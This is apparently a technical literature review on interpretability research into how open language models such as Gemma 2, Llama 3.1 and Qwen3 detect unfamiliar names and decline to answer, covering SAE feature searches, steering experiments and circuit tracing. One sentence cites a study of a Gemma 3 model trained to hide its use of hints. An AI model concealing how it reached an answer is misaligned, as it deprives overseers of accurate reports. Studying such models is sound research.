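The shared-mechanism view is the easiest to refute. It would be much less plausible if a small base model recalled facts about some people, but neither an SAE nor a linear probe could separate their names from names about which the same model recalled nothing.

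Even if familiarity features work equally well at every size, the capability view could still be right about particular facts. If it is, a larger model should decline more questions like the Karpathy one, where the model recognises the name but lacks the answer, and still answer the questions it can.

To separate the effects of capability and post-training, researchers need to vary one and hold the other fixed. Kazei proposes changing the post-training recipe within a single family, and repeating the test at 7 billion parameters and above. The Tülu 3 series, which Kirichenko and colleagues used, already includes suitable checkpoints from successive stages of post-training on a Llama 3.1 base model. If a default of declining appeared between two checkpoints, an increase in size could not explain it. Testing the same recipe at several sizes would show whether the default also depends on size.

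The natural test of the tools view is to study one model with two dictionaries, keeping the prompts, steering and grading the same. If the familiarity features from one dictionary affect whether the model declines to answer and those from the other do not, a similar difference between two models is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

Several of these views can be true together. Pretraining could supply the familiarity signal and post-training could determine whether declining is the default, which is close to what Ferrando and colleagues propose. The shared-mechanism view conflicts with the post-training view only if the default is supposed to be the same in all models. It conflicts with the capability view only if small models are supposed to lack the signal entirely rather than have a coarser version of it.

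Capability and post-training could also interact. Examples of declining on unfamiliar names can teach a model to use its familiarity signal, but only if the signal is good enough. A small model might learn a cruder rule from the same examples, such as declining when a question mentions a recent year. All of Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions in Kazei's test were on questions about events after its training cutoff, which is what such a rule would produce. An experiment would need at least two model sizes and two post-training recipes to detect this interaction.

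The tools view is compatible with all the others, but it can't explain why two chat models reply differently to identical prompts when neither is steered, as the 11-billion-parameter Bielik and Gemma-4-12B did when asked about fabricated athletes.

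## Familiarity features in open models from 2 to 27 billion parameters

The study that described familiarity features in Gemma 2 is the closest to a controlled comparison across sizes. Ferrando and colleagues ran the same search on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, then steered the chat version of each model with the features they found. They were not studying size, and three models can't establish a trend, but the results should show some sign if small models lack these features or if the features grow steadily stronger with size.

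### How the search works

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of about 7,500 basketball players, 10,900 films, 7,900 cities and 8,400 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The database lists several attributes for each entry, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. The base model completes a sentence about each attribute, and a matching program marks the answer right or wrong, allowing for small differences in spelling.

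A name counts as known if the model gets at least two answers right, and as unknown if it gets none right. Leaving out names with exactly one right answer seems sensible, because one right answer can easily be luck (a model can often guess a city's country from the spelling of its name). The researchers accept that the rule still misclassifies some names. A model can make two lucky guesses, or it can know a good deal about a player but none of the facts on the database's short list.

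The next step is to record which features are active at the last token of each name. For any one feature, f_known is the fraction of known names on which it is active at all, and f_unknown is the same fraction for unknown names. The separation score is the difference:

s = f_known − f_unknown

A feature that is active on 180 of 200 known players and 20 of 200 unknown ones scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. For unknown-entity features, the known fraction is subtracted from the unknown fraction. The score depends only on whether a feature is active, not on how strongly it responds.

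To find features that work for more than one kind of name, Ferrando and colleagues compute the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and rank each feature by its lowest score. Suppose one feature scores 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.30 on the four types, and another scores 0.50, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. The second ranks higher despite its lower average, because its lowest score is 0.45 rather than 0.30. The search also excludes any feature that is active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, since it must respond to much besides names. The top-ranked features across all layers become the model's known-entity feature and its unknown-entity feature.

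In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26 and then stay roughly level. The best lowest-of-four score also rises, so middle-layer features tend to be more general and reliable than early ones. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B show the same pattern. Two of the attention heads that extract attributes in Gemma 2 2B are in layers 18 and 20, so the familiarity signal is in place before these heads retrieve facts.

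A search like this compares more than 400,000 features (16,384 in each of 26 layers), and the best of so many could look good by chance. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked this by testing the two best features for Gemma 2 2B, from layers 13 and 15, on the 800 names in the original study's test set. They measured the AUROC, which here is the chance that a feature ranks a randomly chosen known name and a randomly chosen unknown name in the right order (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The known-entity feature scored 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745. Both features therefore do better than chance, but neither is dependable for a single name, and the unknown-entity feature will often get one wrong.

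### The same search in three models

Separation scores are hard to compare between models because each model has its own list of unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues also tested all the models on the same 283 songs, which were released after August 2024, later than the models' training data. Ideally, the known-entity feature would be active on none of these titles and the unknown-entity feature on all of them.

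| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature active on new songs | 6% | 13.4% | 22% |
| Unknown-entity feature active on new songs | 53% | 76% | 55% |
| Known-entity steering raises attention to the name more than a random feature does | 10 of 10 tests | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unknown-entity steering lowers attention to the name more than a random feature does | 9 of 10 tests | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
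| Unknown-entity steering makes the chat model decline | Almost always | More often, from a high starting rate | More often, but less than in Gemma 2 2B |

The results mostly don't follow model size. Llama 3.1 8B has the most responsive unknown-entity feature, and the two Gemma models are almost equal on that measure, although one is more than three times the size of the other. Only the known-entity feature's false-alarm rate rises with size, which would make the larger models worse at this task. But the rate is 13.4% in Llama and 22% in the larger Gemma, and a difference of about a billion parameters is unlikely to explain that gap.

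The false alarms may occur because songwriters reuse titles and common phrases, so a new song can have a name that appeared many times in the model's training data. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may overlap with that data.

Llama's 76% may also overstate how well its unknown-entity feature detects new songs. The feature is active on 2.6% of all tokens in ordinary web text, compared with 0.5% for Gemma 2 2B and 0.9% for Gemma 2 9B. A feature that is active more often in general will also be active on more new songs. Separating sensitivity from accuracy would require measuring the same feature's activity on songs that Llama knows.

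### Attention to the name

The attention tests in the table concern how the features might affect recall. When Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence about the famous basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the attention head in layer 20 promotes words such as "NBA" and "basketball", and the head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. If a familiarity feature helps set this attention, steering with it should change how much information the heads retrieve.

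Ferrando and colleagues steered each model on 100 prompts with its top known-entity and unknown-entity features, and compared each change in attention with the changes from ten random features at the same strength. The known-entity feature reliably raised attention in both Gemma models and usually raised it in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention in Gemma 2 2B and Llama, but in Gemma 2 9B it outperformed only one of the ten random features.

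The larger Gemma's second-ranked unknown-entity feature beat nine out of ten random features, so that last result alone doesn't show that the model has lost part of the mechanism. The search ranks features by how well they separate names, and the top-ranked feature may not have the most influence on later layers. Anyone who tests only the top feature from each model could mistake an accident of ranking for an effect of model size.

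### Steering the chat models

For each type of entity, the researchers asked the chat models 100 questions about unknown names and counted the replies that contained a stock phrase for declining to answer. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some of the questions. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them for every type of entity, while turning up the known-entity feature made it decline only slightly less often than without steering.

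They also ran a test that needs no large dose. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that nothing in the model could write along the unknown-entity direction:

W_new = W − W dᵀd

Here d is the feature's direction, written as a unit row vector. Multiplying W by dᵀd gives the part of each row of W that lies along d, and the subtraction removes it. The edited Gemma 2 2B declined to answer much less often. This is better evidence than steering that the model relies on the direction, although deleting a direction from the whole network may also remove other information that lies along it.

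The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models. In Llama, this is partly because the unsteered chat model already declines a large share of questions about unknown names, so steering can't add much. Ferrando and colleagues therefore tested steering on known names as well. Turning up the known-entity feature in Llama did not reduce declining, and a ceiling can't explain this result because the high starting rate left plenty of room for a reduction.

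This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. There, turning up the familiarity features almost eliminated the apology for an invented name, while turning up the "unknown name" features on a question about Michael Jordan changed nothing. In the open models, the unknown-entity feature has a strong effect and the known-entity feature has a weak one or none. The two studies used different tools, steering strengths and questions, so the contrast may disappear in a matched comparison. Still, because of this contrast, the open-model results support the Haiku account less directly than they seem to. They show that familiarity and abstention are connected, but not that familiarity suppresses a default tendency to decline.

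Ferrando and colleagues also tested how these features affect the models' reports about their own knowledge, using questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no". Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the unknown-entity feature moved answers about known names towards "No", and steering with the known-entity feature moved answers about unknown names slightly further towards "Yes". Gemma 2 9B behaved similarly.

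### Familiar names and predictable words

The features could be tracking something simpler than familiarity, namely how predictable a name's last token is. The last token of a famous name is usually easier to predict than that of an obscure one. For example, almost any model assigns a high probability to "James" after "LeBron", while "Brown" is one of many plausible tokens after "Wilson". A feature that responded only to easily predicted tokens would therefore separate known from unknown names quite well without carrying any information about whether the model can recall facts.

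Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the familiarity features track how predictable a token is, which they call the token likelihood hypothesis. They ran the models on ordinary web text and measured, at every token, how active each feature was and what probability the model had given that token beforehand. If the hypothesis were right, the two should be strongly correlated. The correlations in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were 0.067, 0.062 and 0.003 for the known-entity feature, and 0.000, 0.009 and 0.047 for the unknown-entity feature. They call these correlations negligible and conclude that predictability alone can't explain the features.

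The test is weaker than these numbers suggest, because a feature that is rarely active can't have a high correlation with anything that varies across all tokens. For a feature that is simply on or off, the correlation is

r = δ √(p(1 − p)) / σ

where p is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is on, δ is how much more predictable those tokens are than the rest, and σ is the standard deviation of the probabilities. The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens. If σ is 0.35, which is a plausible value for probabilities spread between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.067 corresponds to a δ of about 0.30. The tokens on which this feature is active could therefore be 30 percentage points more predictable than other tokens, and the correlation would still look negligible.

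By the same reasoning, Llama's 0.003 is negligible, and so is the zero for Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity feature. Ferrando and colleagues report that tokens with an active unknown-entity feature tend to be somewhat less predictable than average, but they describe the effect as modest. The objection could therefore still hold for the known-entity features of the two Gemma models, but it looks weak elsewhere. A direct test would match known and unknown names on the probability of their last token and check whether the features still separate them.

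### A feature for uncertainty

The familiarity features respond to a name, whatever the user asks about it. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that depends on the question. They excluded questions on which a chat model abstained and searched for features whose activity just before the reply differed most between right and wrong answers. The best one had an AUROC of 0.732, so it ranked a wrong answer above a right one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation".

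This looks like the more sophisticated signal that the Karpathy mistake would require, but it comes from a different model than the Gemma 2 2B results. Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, has none for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so the researchers used Gemma 2B IT, a first-generation Gemma chat model with 18 layers instead of 26. They left out questions about basketball players because that model declined to answer almost all of them. They found a similar separation in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, so the feature isn't unique to the older model, but the study can't show how it changes between the two sizes of Gemma 2.

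### What the features do at ordinary strengths

The steering experiments added a direction about twice as long as the residual stream. In the example Ferrando and colleagues print, Gemma 2 2B is asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to the model, was born. Without steering it answers Berlin, and at a strength of 100 it still answers, with Germany. It declines at 200, 300 and 400. At 500 it calls Barnhorst a professional soccer player, at 600 it declines again, and from 700 upwards its replies begin with stray characters or fragments. Clean abstentions occur in a fairly narrow range of strengths, well above anything that happens naturally.

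Che and Li measured how far steering pushes the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B above its normal range. On 400 questions about unknown names, the feature's activation never exceeded about 32 without steering, and steering at the published strength raised it to about 118. They first confirmed that this steering makes the model decline more often, with declining rising from 33% to 79% of replies. They used a language model to grade the replies, after checking its labels against those of two people. Ferrando and colleagues' phrase-matching rule would have counted 92% of the same steered replies as abstentions, so 13 points of the effect depend on the grading method.

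The next experiment set the feature to chosen values at only the last token of the name. At 15.5, which is higher than the feature reaches on about 95% of unedited questions, the rate of declining rose from 37% to 38.5%, which could easily be chance. At 118, it rose to 49%. A strong but natural signal of unfamiliarity therefore hardly affected the replies. Even the extreme value had much less effect than in the original experiment, which also steered the tokens after the name.

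In a second experiment, Che and Li paired each of 148 questions about a known name with a similar question about an unknown one. The model declined 30% of the questions about known names and 58% of those about unknown names, a gap of about 28 points. Che and Li then copied a feature's value from the question about the unknown name into the question about the known name. If the feature were responsible for the gap, the model should then decline about as often as it does for unknown names. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value closed about 12% of the gap, and copying the known-entity feature's value closed about 5%. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero.

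Lowering the known-entity feature on a familiar name to the value it has on an unfamiliar one is close to a direct test of the default abstention in the Haiku account. This raised the rate of declining by only 1.4 points (95% interval −4.1 to 6.8). Giving unknown names the high value reduced declining by 5.4 points, which is at the edge of statistical significance. Perhaps familiarity does reduce declining in Gemma 2 2B, but through many features that each contribute little.

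Che and Li tested something like this possibility without a dictionary. They used the difference between the average residual streams for known and unknown names as a direction, which can include whatever mixture of features separates the two groups. They ran the same copying experiment with this direction in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of questions declined | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
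|---|---|---|
| Known name | 30% | 30% |
| Known name, with the value from an unknown name | 38% | 70% |
| Unknown name | 58% | 75% |
| Unknown name, with the value from a known name | 41% | 72% |

Making a known name look unfamiliar causes Llama to decline almost as often as it does for unknown names, but making an unknown name look familiar barely reduces how often it declines. In Gemma, making an unknown name look familiar removes about 60% of the gap in declining between unknown and known names, while the reverse edit produces only about a quarter of it. Other parts of the model may hold the same information and compensate for what an edit removes, so the weak effects don't prove that the direction is unused.

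The Llama result fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that Llama's known-entity feature did not make it decline less often. It also suggests that two chat models can both decline more often for unfamiliar names, but through different mechanisms.

To check whether the method was insensitive, Che and Li ran a control in Gemma 2 2B using a direction associated with declining when instructed to. Setting it to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so edits of ordinary size can change this model's behavior.

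The experiments also showed that the edited token carries the useful information. Gemma 2 2B answers more questions correctly when a prompt uses a common name such as "Battlefield Play4Free" than when it uses a rare abbreviation such as "BFP4F", by about 11 points on average. Copying the whole residual stream from the last token of the common name recovered nearly all of this advantage, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. That feature indicates familiarity, and its counterpart strongly affects the model's behavior when amplified enough, but the model seems to rely mostly on other information.

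### A replication at 27 billion parameters

Vicentino extended the search to Qwen3.6-27B, which is about ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B and was trained to reason at length before answering. As in the models Ferrando and colleagues studied, some features separate known from unknown names across entity types, and the signal is strongest in the middle of the network. The best single feature, in layer 31, had an AUROC of 0.814.

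A plain linear probe in the next layer scored 0.887, and the direction between the two group averages scored 0.859. Vicentino calls the feature and the probe statistically indistinguishable. Their 95% intervals overlap (0.731 to 0.898 for the feature and 0.823 to 0.941 for the probe), but they are so wide that the probe could still be considerably better. Vicentino thinks the SAE adds interpretability but no accuracy. Someone who only wants to know whether a model has the signal can therefore train a probe, without having to establish that the dictionary is good enough.

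The 0.814 is not directly comparable with the 0.874 and 0.745 from Gemma 2 2B, because the names, dictionaries and labels all differ. The figures show that the signal exists at both sizes and is imperfect at both, but they don't show that ten times as many parameters make no difference.

Steering gave a different result from the one in Gemma. Turning a single feature up or down did not change how well calibrated the model's abstention was. The two results do not quite contradict each other, because Ferrando and colleagues measured how often a model declined to answer, not whether it declined the right questions.

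Vicentino then deleted 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of deleting 200 random features, which would normally count as strong evidence of a mechanism for calibration. But when Claude graded the replies for correctness, the results showed that the deletion had made the model confabulate. On names labelled as known, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to 0%. The remaining replies, many of them presumably abstentions, fell from 30% to 23%.

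On the Haiku account, removing signals of familiarity from questions about known names should have produced more abstentions, but it seems to have produced fewer. The features may instead have been helping the model retrieve facts, so that without them it answered just as readily but with less information. Alternatively, the 200 features may have included some that signal unfamiliarity, and removing those should reduce abstentions.

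The starting rates are also strange. The model correctly answers only 8% of questions about known names, so "known" can hardly mean what it means in Ferrando and colleagues' study, unless the questions were much harder or the grader much stricter. That makes the experiment a poor test of what familiarity does for names the model can recall facts about. Its lesson about method is more widely useful. A control with random features can rule out a generic disturbance, but someone still has to read the replies to tell whether the change was an improvement.

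### Related searches, and models below 2 billion parameters

Several other groups have looked for directions connected with missing knowledge. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder built a set of prompts about unknown entities and extracted directions associated with made-up facts. They report that steering along these directions changes the model's behaviour with little disruption to the rest of its output. *MoRFI* (2026) looks for features whose activity rises or falls steadily as the share of facts new to the model grows in the fine-tuning data. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, steering with single features recovered some of the factual accuracy lost in fine-tuning. This is good evidence that individual features can affect access to knowledge in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but it concerns accuracy, not abstention.

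*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) covers four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including the smallest model in any of these studies. From layer 5 onwards, a linear direction perfectly separates fake entities from real ones. Steering along this direction does little to make the models decline to answer and can even make them fabricate more, apparently because a mechanism that copies the name into the reply overrides the signal that the entity may be fake. Another direction does make the models decline, but it is poor at detecting fake entities.

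The cosine between the two directions is between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models, so they are roughly 80 degrees apart. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the other one raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test. The separation between detecting and declining exists before instruction tuning and looks much the same at 1 billion parameters as at 9 billion. This counts equally against the idea that small models lack a signal of unfamiliarity and the idea that finding such a signal, at any of these sizes, explains why a model declines.

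Fake entities are an easy case, though, and a direction computed from labelled examples differs from a feature that an SAE finds without labels. Web searches up to December 2026 found no study that applies Ferrando and colleagues' search to a model below 2 billion parameters. The closest is Kazei's work on Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei found an SAE feature for the opening words of an abstention and no concentrated feature for confabulation, but did not rank features by how well they separate known from unknown names.

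Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Looking for familiarity features in all of them with one method would allow a better comparison, because it would cover a hundredfold range of sizes with a single developer and a single family of dictionaries. The same literature searches found no study that has used these dictionaries to look for familiarity features.

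## What open circuit tracing shows in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B

A search for single familiarity features can show that a model distinguishes unfamiliar names from familiar ones, but not how that signal reaches the reply. Researchers can trace that path in open models with circuit-tracer, Hanna and colleagues' implementation of the attribution-graph method used to study Haiku. Anthropic announced the library on May 29, 2025. One person has since used it to repeat the Jordan and Batkin comparison in Gemma 2 2B. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent for Llama 3.2 1B.

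### How circuit-tracer works

The user loads a model with transcoders for all its MLP layers and gives it a prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in Hanna and colleagues' sample code. The library selects the ten most likely next tokens to explain, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. It can also explain the difference between two outputs, which is useful for studying abstention because a researcher can examine what pushed the model towards the first word of an apology and away from "basketball".

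The library then works backwards from the output. With the attention patterns held fixed, one backward pass from a feature gives the exact contribution of every earlier feature, input token and error node. Repeating the pass for other features produces the full graph.

The user next prunes the graph, for example to the nodes that carry 80% of the influence on the output, and labels the remaining features by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly. Finally, to test the labels, the user picks a feature by its layer and token position, sets it to a new value, and compares the model's output before and after.

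Hanna and colleagues tried this on a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Gemma 2 2B gave the completion "Austin" a probability of 44%, and the graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features, found with a sentence about Oakland, to ten times their original value. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. Researchers can therefore use the library to find and test an intermediate step in a model of this size, although this test needed strong interventions.

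### Per-layer and cross-layer versions

Per-layer transcoders are available for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the dense Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues also trained two sets of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, with about 426,000 and 2.5 million features, and one set for Llama 3.2 1B, with about 524,000.

Cross-layer transcoders are much bigger than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, a per-layer set has 26 output matrices, while a cross-layer set has 351 (26 + 25 + … + 1) because each layer's features write to that layer and every later one.

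Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders in the *Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. A score of 0.6 means that 40% of the influence comes from what the transcoders failed to capture. Cross-layer transcoders scored higher in both GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, but per-layer ones were not dramatically worse.

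The landscape report also notes that in many graphs, error nodes are so common that researchers can't trace the circuit they want. Default abstention depends on suppressive links, and the report lists finding these links as an open question.

### A replication on Gemma 2 2B

The Jordan and Batkin probabilities for base Gemma 2 2B come from a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum write-up that uses circuit-tracer with per-layer transcoders. It pairs five famous names with invented ones: Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin, Barack Obama with Zarkon Helmfist, Albert Einstein with Professor Quixley, the Eiffel Tower with the Glorpnax Tower, and Lionel Messi with Darko Plivnic.

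Only two of the five pairs show a clear difference, although the write-up describes one in all five. The model assigns a much higher probability to Jordan's sport than to Batkin's, and it predicts "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower with 47% probability but continues the Glorpnax sentence with "the". In the other three pairs, the most likely next word is the same for both names ("the" or "of"), because the informative word would come later.

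For the main experiment, the author found 4,697 features that were active on the Jordan sentence and inactive on the Batkin sentence, then switched them on in the Batkin sentence at several strengths. A strength of 1× presumably means their activity on the Jordan sentence.

| Strength | Probability of "basketball" for Batkin | Likeliest next word |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.4% | "golf", 12.1% |
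| 1× | 8.7% | "golf", 14.4% |
| 2× | 12.5% | "basketball", 12.5% |
| 5× | 1.6% | "course", 28.3% |
| 10× | 0.6% | "course", 23.3% |

With the copied features at double strength, "basketball" narrowly becomes the top answer. At five times, the output no longer makes sense. The author concludes that the features are sufficient to induce hallucination, but the model was already guessing before the intervention, and the copied features changed its top answer from golf to basketball. The author acknowledges that there was also no refusal to remove, since a base model does not typically decline to answer. The experiment therefore cannot show whether chat models decline by default.

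The experiment also does not isolate familiarity, because the 4,697 copied features probably include those for Jordan's sport and teams as well as any general signal that his name is familiar. Copying facts about a basketball player should make "basketball" more likely even if the model has no familiarity signal. A pure familiarity signal should make the model more likely to name a sport, but not Jordan's in particular. Something like that happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where turning up the general "known answer" features for Batkin produced chess. Copying the features of a famous tennis player would be an easy check in Gemma. If "tennis" becomes more likely and "basketball" does not, the copying transfers facts.

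The effect is also small. At normal strength, the copied features close about 8% of the gap between Batkin's 3.4% and Jordan's 72.8%, and at double strength they close about 13%. Batkin's own features remain active, which may keep the probability low. The write-up gives no result for adding random features at the same strengths, so part of the rise could come from disturbing the model in general rather than from these particular features.

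The author repeated some of the experiments in Arabic, and one result supports the idea that copying features transfers facts. In Arabic, the model's most likely location for the Eiffel Tower is Dubai, at 31.9%. Copying the tower's features onto an invented tower at double strength raised the probability of "Dubai" from 2.8% to 7.5%, so the model's mistake about the Eiffel Tower carried over.

The Arabic version of the Jordan test is harder to interpret. It compares Michael Jordan with Muhammad Batkin, so the first names differ too. It also tracks the word for "ball", which begins the Arabic names of both basketball and football. Its probability rose from 18.7% to 28.0% at normal steering strength but fell to 5.2% at double strength, even though the English test still worked at that strength. At higher strengths, the model began to produce German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words. The author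 suggests that Arabic features overlap with those for other languages. However, strong steering can also produce odd words by damaging the model's computation.

### Reanalysing the deletion experiments

Deleting the 4,697 features from the Jordan sentence lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 points, from 72.8% to 42.3%. Deleting 4,697 random features lowered it by 29.2 points on average. The author reports this as a failed control and infers that Gemma 2 2B recognises entities through thousands of features rather than through a small circuit like Haiku's.

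The control was almost certain to give a similar result. According to the write-up, 5,804 features were active on the Jordan sentence. Deleting an inactive feature changes nothing, so the random features whose deletion caused the 29-point drop were presumably active. Any set of 4,697 features drawn from those 5,804 must include at least 3,590 of the Jordan-only features, or 76% of the set, provided both counts use the same units. The two sets therefore shared most of their features, so the similar drops are not evidence for or against a small circuit.

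Choosing features that are active on one prompt but not another is also a very loose criterion. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and compared the model's graphs before and after. By this criterion, about 94% of the features in the edited graph were new. When they counted only changes larger than those on related prompts that the edit should not affect, 14% remained. Replacing "Jordan" with "Batkin" may cause a similar turnover, most of it unrelated to familiarity.

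The forum author also looked for features that several known names share, and found 106 that were active for Jordan, Obama and Einstein but for none of the invented names. Deleting them lowered the result by 1.8 points, while deleting 535 random features lowered it by 7.0 points on average. The author concludes that the shared features matter less than random ones, but the random set was five times as large. The drop per feature was 0.017 points for the shared set and 0.013 for the random set, which reverses the ranking.

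That reversal is not reliable either, because it assumes that damage grows in proportion to the number of deleted features. In the write-up's figures, deleting 4,697 random features instead of 535 is 8.8 times as many deletions but does only 4.2 times as much damage. If damage follows the same power law for smaller sets, deleting 106 random features would do about 2.4 points of damage, slightly more than the 1.8 for the shared features. So the shared features might matter more than random ones, less, or about the same. The author would need to delete 106 random features to find out.

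Whether a feature is active is a poor guide to whether it influences the answer. According to a post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, two features can both be active on a prompt but connect to different later features, so that only one affects the output.

Friedman and Song instead selected features partly by how much their influence on the answer changed after an edit. Boosting the top 5% of these features raised the new answer's score by 9.98 (on the raw scale that the model converts into probabilities). Boosting the same number of features chosen only by their influence on the answer raised it by 5.90. The method had no such advantage for suppressing the old answer. But for both boosting the new answer and suppressing the old one, its features had a much larger effect than random sets of the same size, so a group of features chosen for its role can pass a fair control in this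 model.

The forum write-up also reports that invented names activate more features than famous ones, with 7,035 for Batkin and 5,804 for Jordan. This may partly reflect the length of the names, since Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows linearly with prompt length. The Jordan sentence has seven tokens, including the start marker. If "Batkin" takes two tokens where "Jordan" takes one, the extra token alone would increase the number of active features by about 14%, compared with the observed increase of 21%.

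### Llama 3.2 1B

A broad but not exhaustive search of the research literature up to December 2026 found no published trace of known-entity or abstention features in Llama 3.2 1B. If one exists, it isn't well known. Part of the reason may be that Neuronpedia, a website for tracing circuits without writing code, supported Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B but not Llama when Hanna and colleagues described it.

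The cross-layer transcoder for Llama does contain features that can control the model's output. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used it to change the rhymes in short poems by suppressing the features for the natural rhyme and turning up a feature for a different word. Adding the new feature at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of the word "that" to 77.7%, more than 100,000 times its starting value.

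Jacopin found only 28 usable rhyme words in Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 98 in the smaller of the two Gemma sets, so Llama may also lack a familiarity feature.

Other researchers have traced different behaviours in Llama 3.2 1B. The landscape report describes features that mark the end of a clause and affect how the model continues an ambiguous fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file". *Risk and Refusal* (2026) presents graphs of how three small models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, reply to messages that disclose suicidal thoughts. It treats the graphs as descriptions of recurring concepts and makes no causal claims. Neither study examines missing knowledge, so it is unknown whether Llama 3.2 1B has anything like Haiku's circuit.

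### Chat models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3

Several studies have traced open chat models, but the same searches found none that looks at familiar and unfamiliar names. *CodeCircuit* (2026) runs circuit-tracer on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to predict whether the model's code is correct. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar applied cross-layer transcoders to a chat version of Gemma 3 1B that they had trained to hide its use of hints. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the shapes of graphs for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers that the chat version of Gemma 3 4B gave about images.

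*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory in AI assistants, offers the most evidence on model size. The researchers traced circuits in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and in chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B. The tasks were to extract facts from a conversation, to decide whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact, and to use facts to answer a question. For each task, the researchers deleted the circuit's ten main features and compared the effect with that of deleting ten random active features from the same layers and token position, averaged over five random draws.

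In Qwen3-0.6B, deleting the features for the decision changed the probability of the model's choice by 26 points more than deleting random ones. Deleting the features for extracting facts had no detectable effect at that size, but a 70-point effect at 4 billion parameters. Gemma 3 also had a decision circuit at a smaller size, 1 billion parameters, and circuits for the facts only at 4 billion.

A small chat model might likewise have a circuit for choosing whether to answer before it has a reliable way to tell whether it knows the answer. It would then decline in roughly the way a large model does, but on the wrong questions. This is only an analogy, because using facts from a conversation is a different task from recalling them from training.

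The study also shows a problem with comparing models of different sizes. With ten features deleted, the effect for fact extraction was 70 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 22 in the 8-billion-parameter model. With 100 deleted, the effects were 72 and 36 points, respectively. The larger model's circuit seems to be spread over more features, so a test with a fixed number of features makes it look weaker than it is. Ferrando and colleagues steered with one feature at a time, which may partly explain why their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in Gemma 2 2B.

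### Do transcoders show the real circuit?

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* illustrates the main objection to these tools with an artificial model. The model's first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The trained cross-layer transcoder gave the right output every time without activating any second-layer features, because its first-layer features had memorised the possible inputs and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder's circuit therefore left out a step that the model needs to produce the answer.

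The researchers blame the usual penalty for active features, which grows slowly as an active feature writes to more layers. A feature that writes equally strongly to nine layers incurs about three times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty. Training therefore favours a few early features that write directly to many later layers.

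They also found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B. In its cross-layer graphs, nearly all the contribution to the answer came from the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth. They then studied how the model recites a standard software licence. The per-layer transcoders had features for present-tense verbs that were also active on other texts and changed the model's output when steered, but the cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent.

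Familiarity features could disappear from a graph in the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, they separate known from unknown names best from about layer 9 onwards. A cross-layer graph might skip them and connect early features for the name "Jordan" directly to "basketball". A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model has no general familiarity signal.

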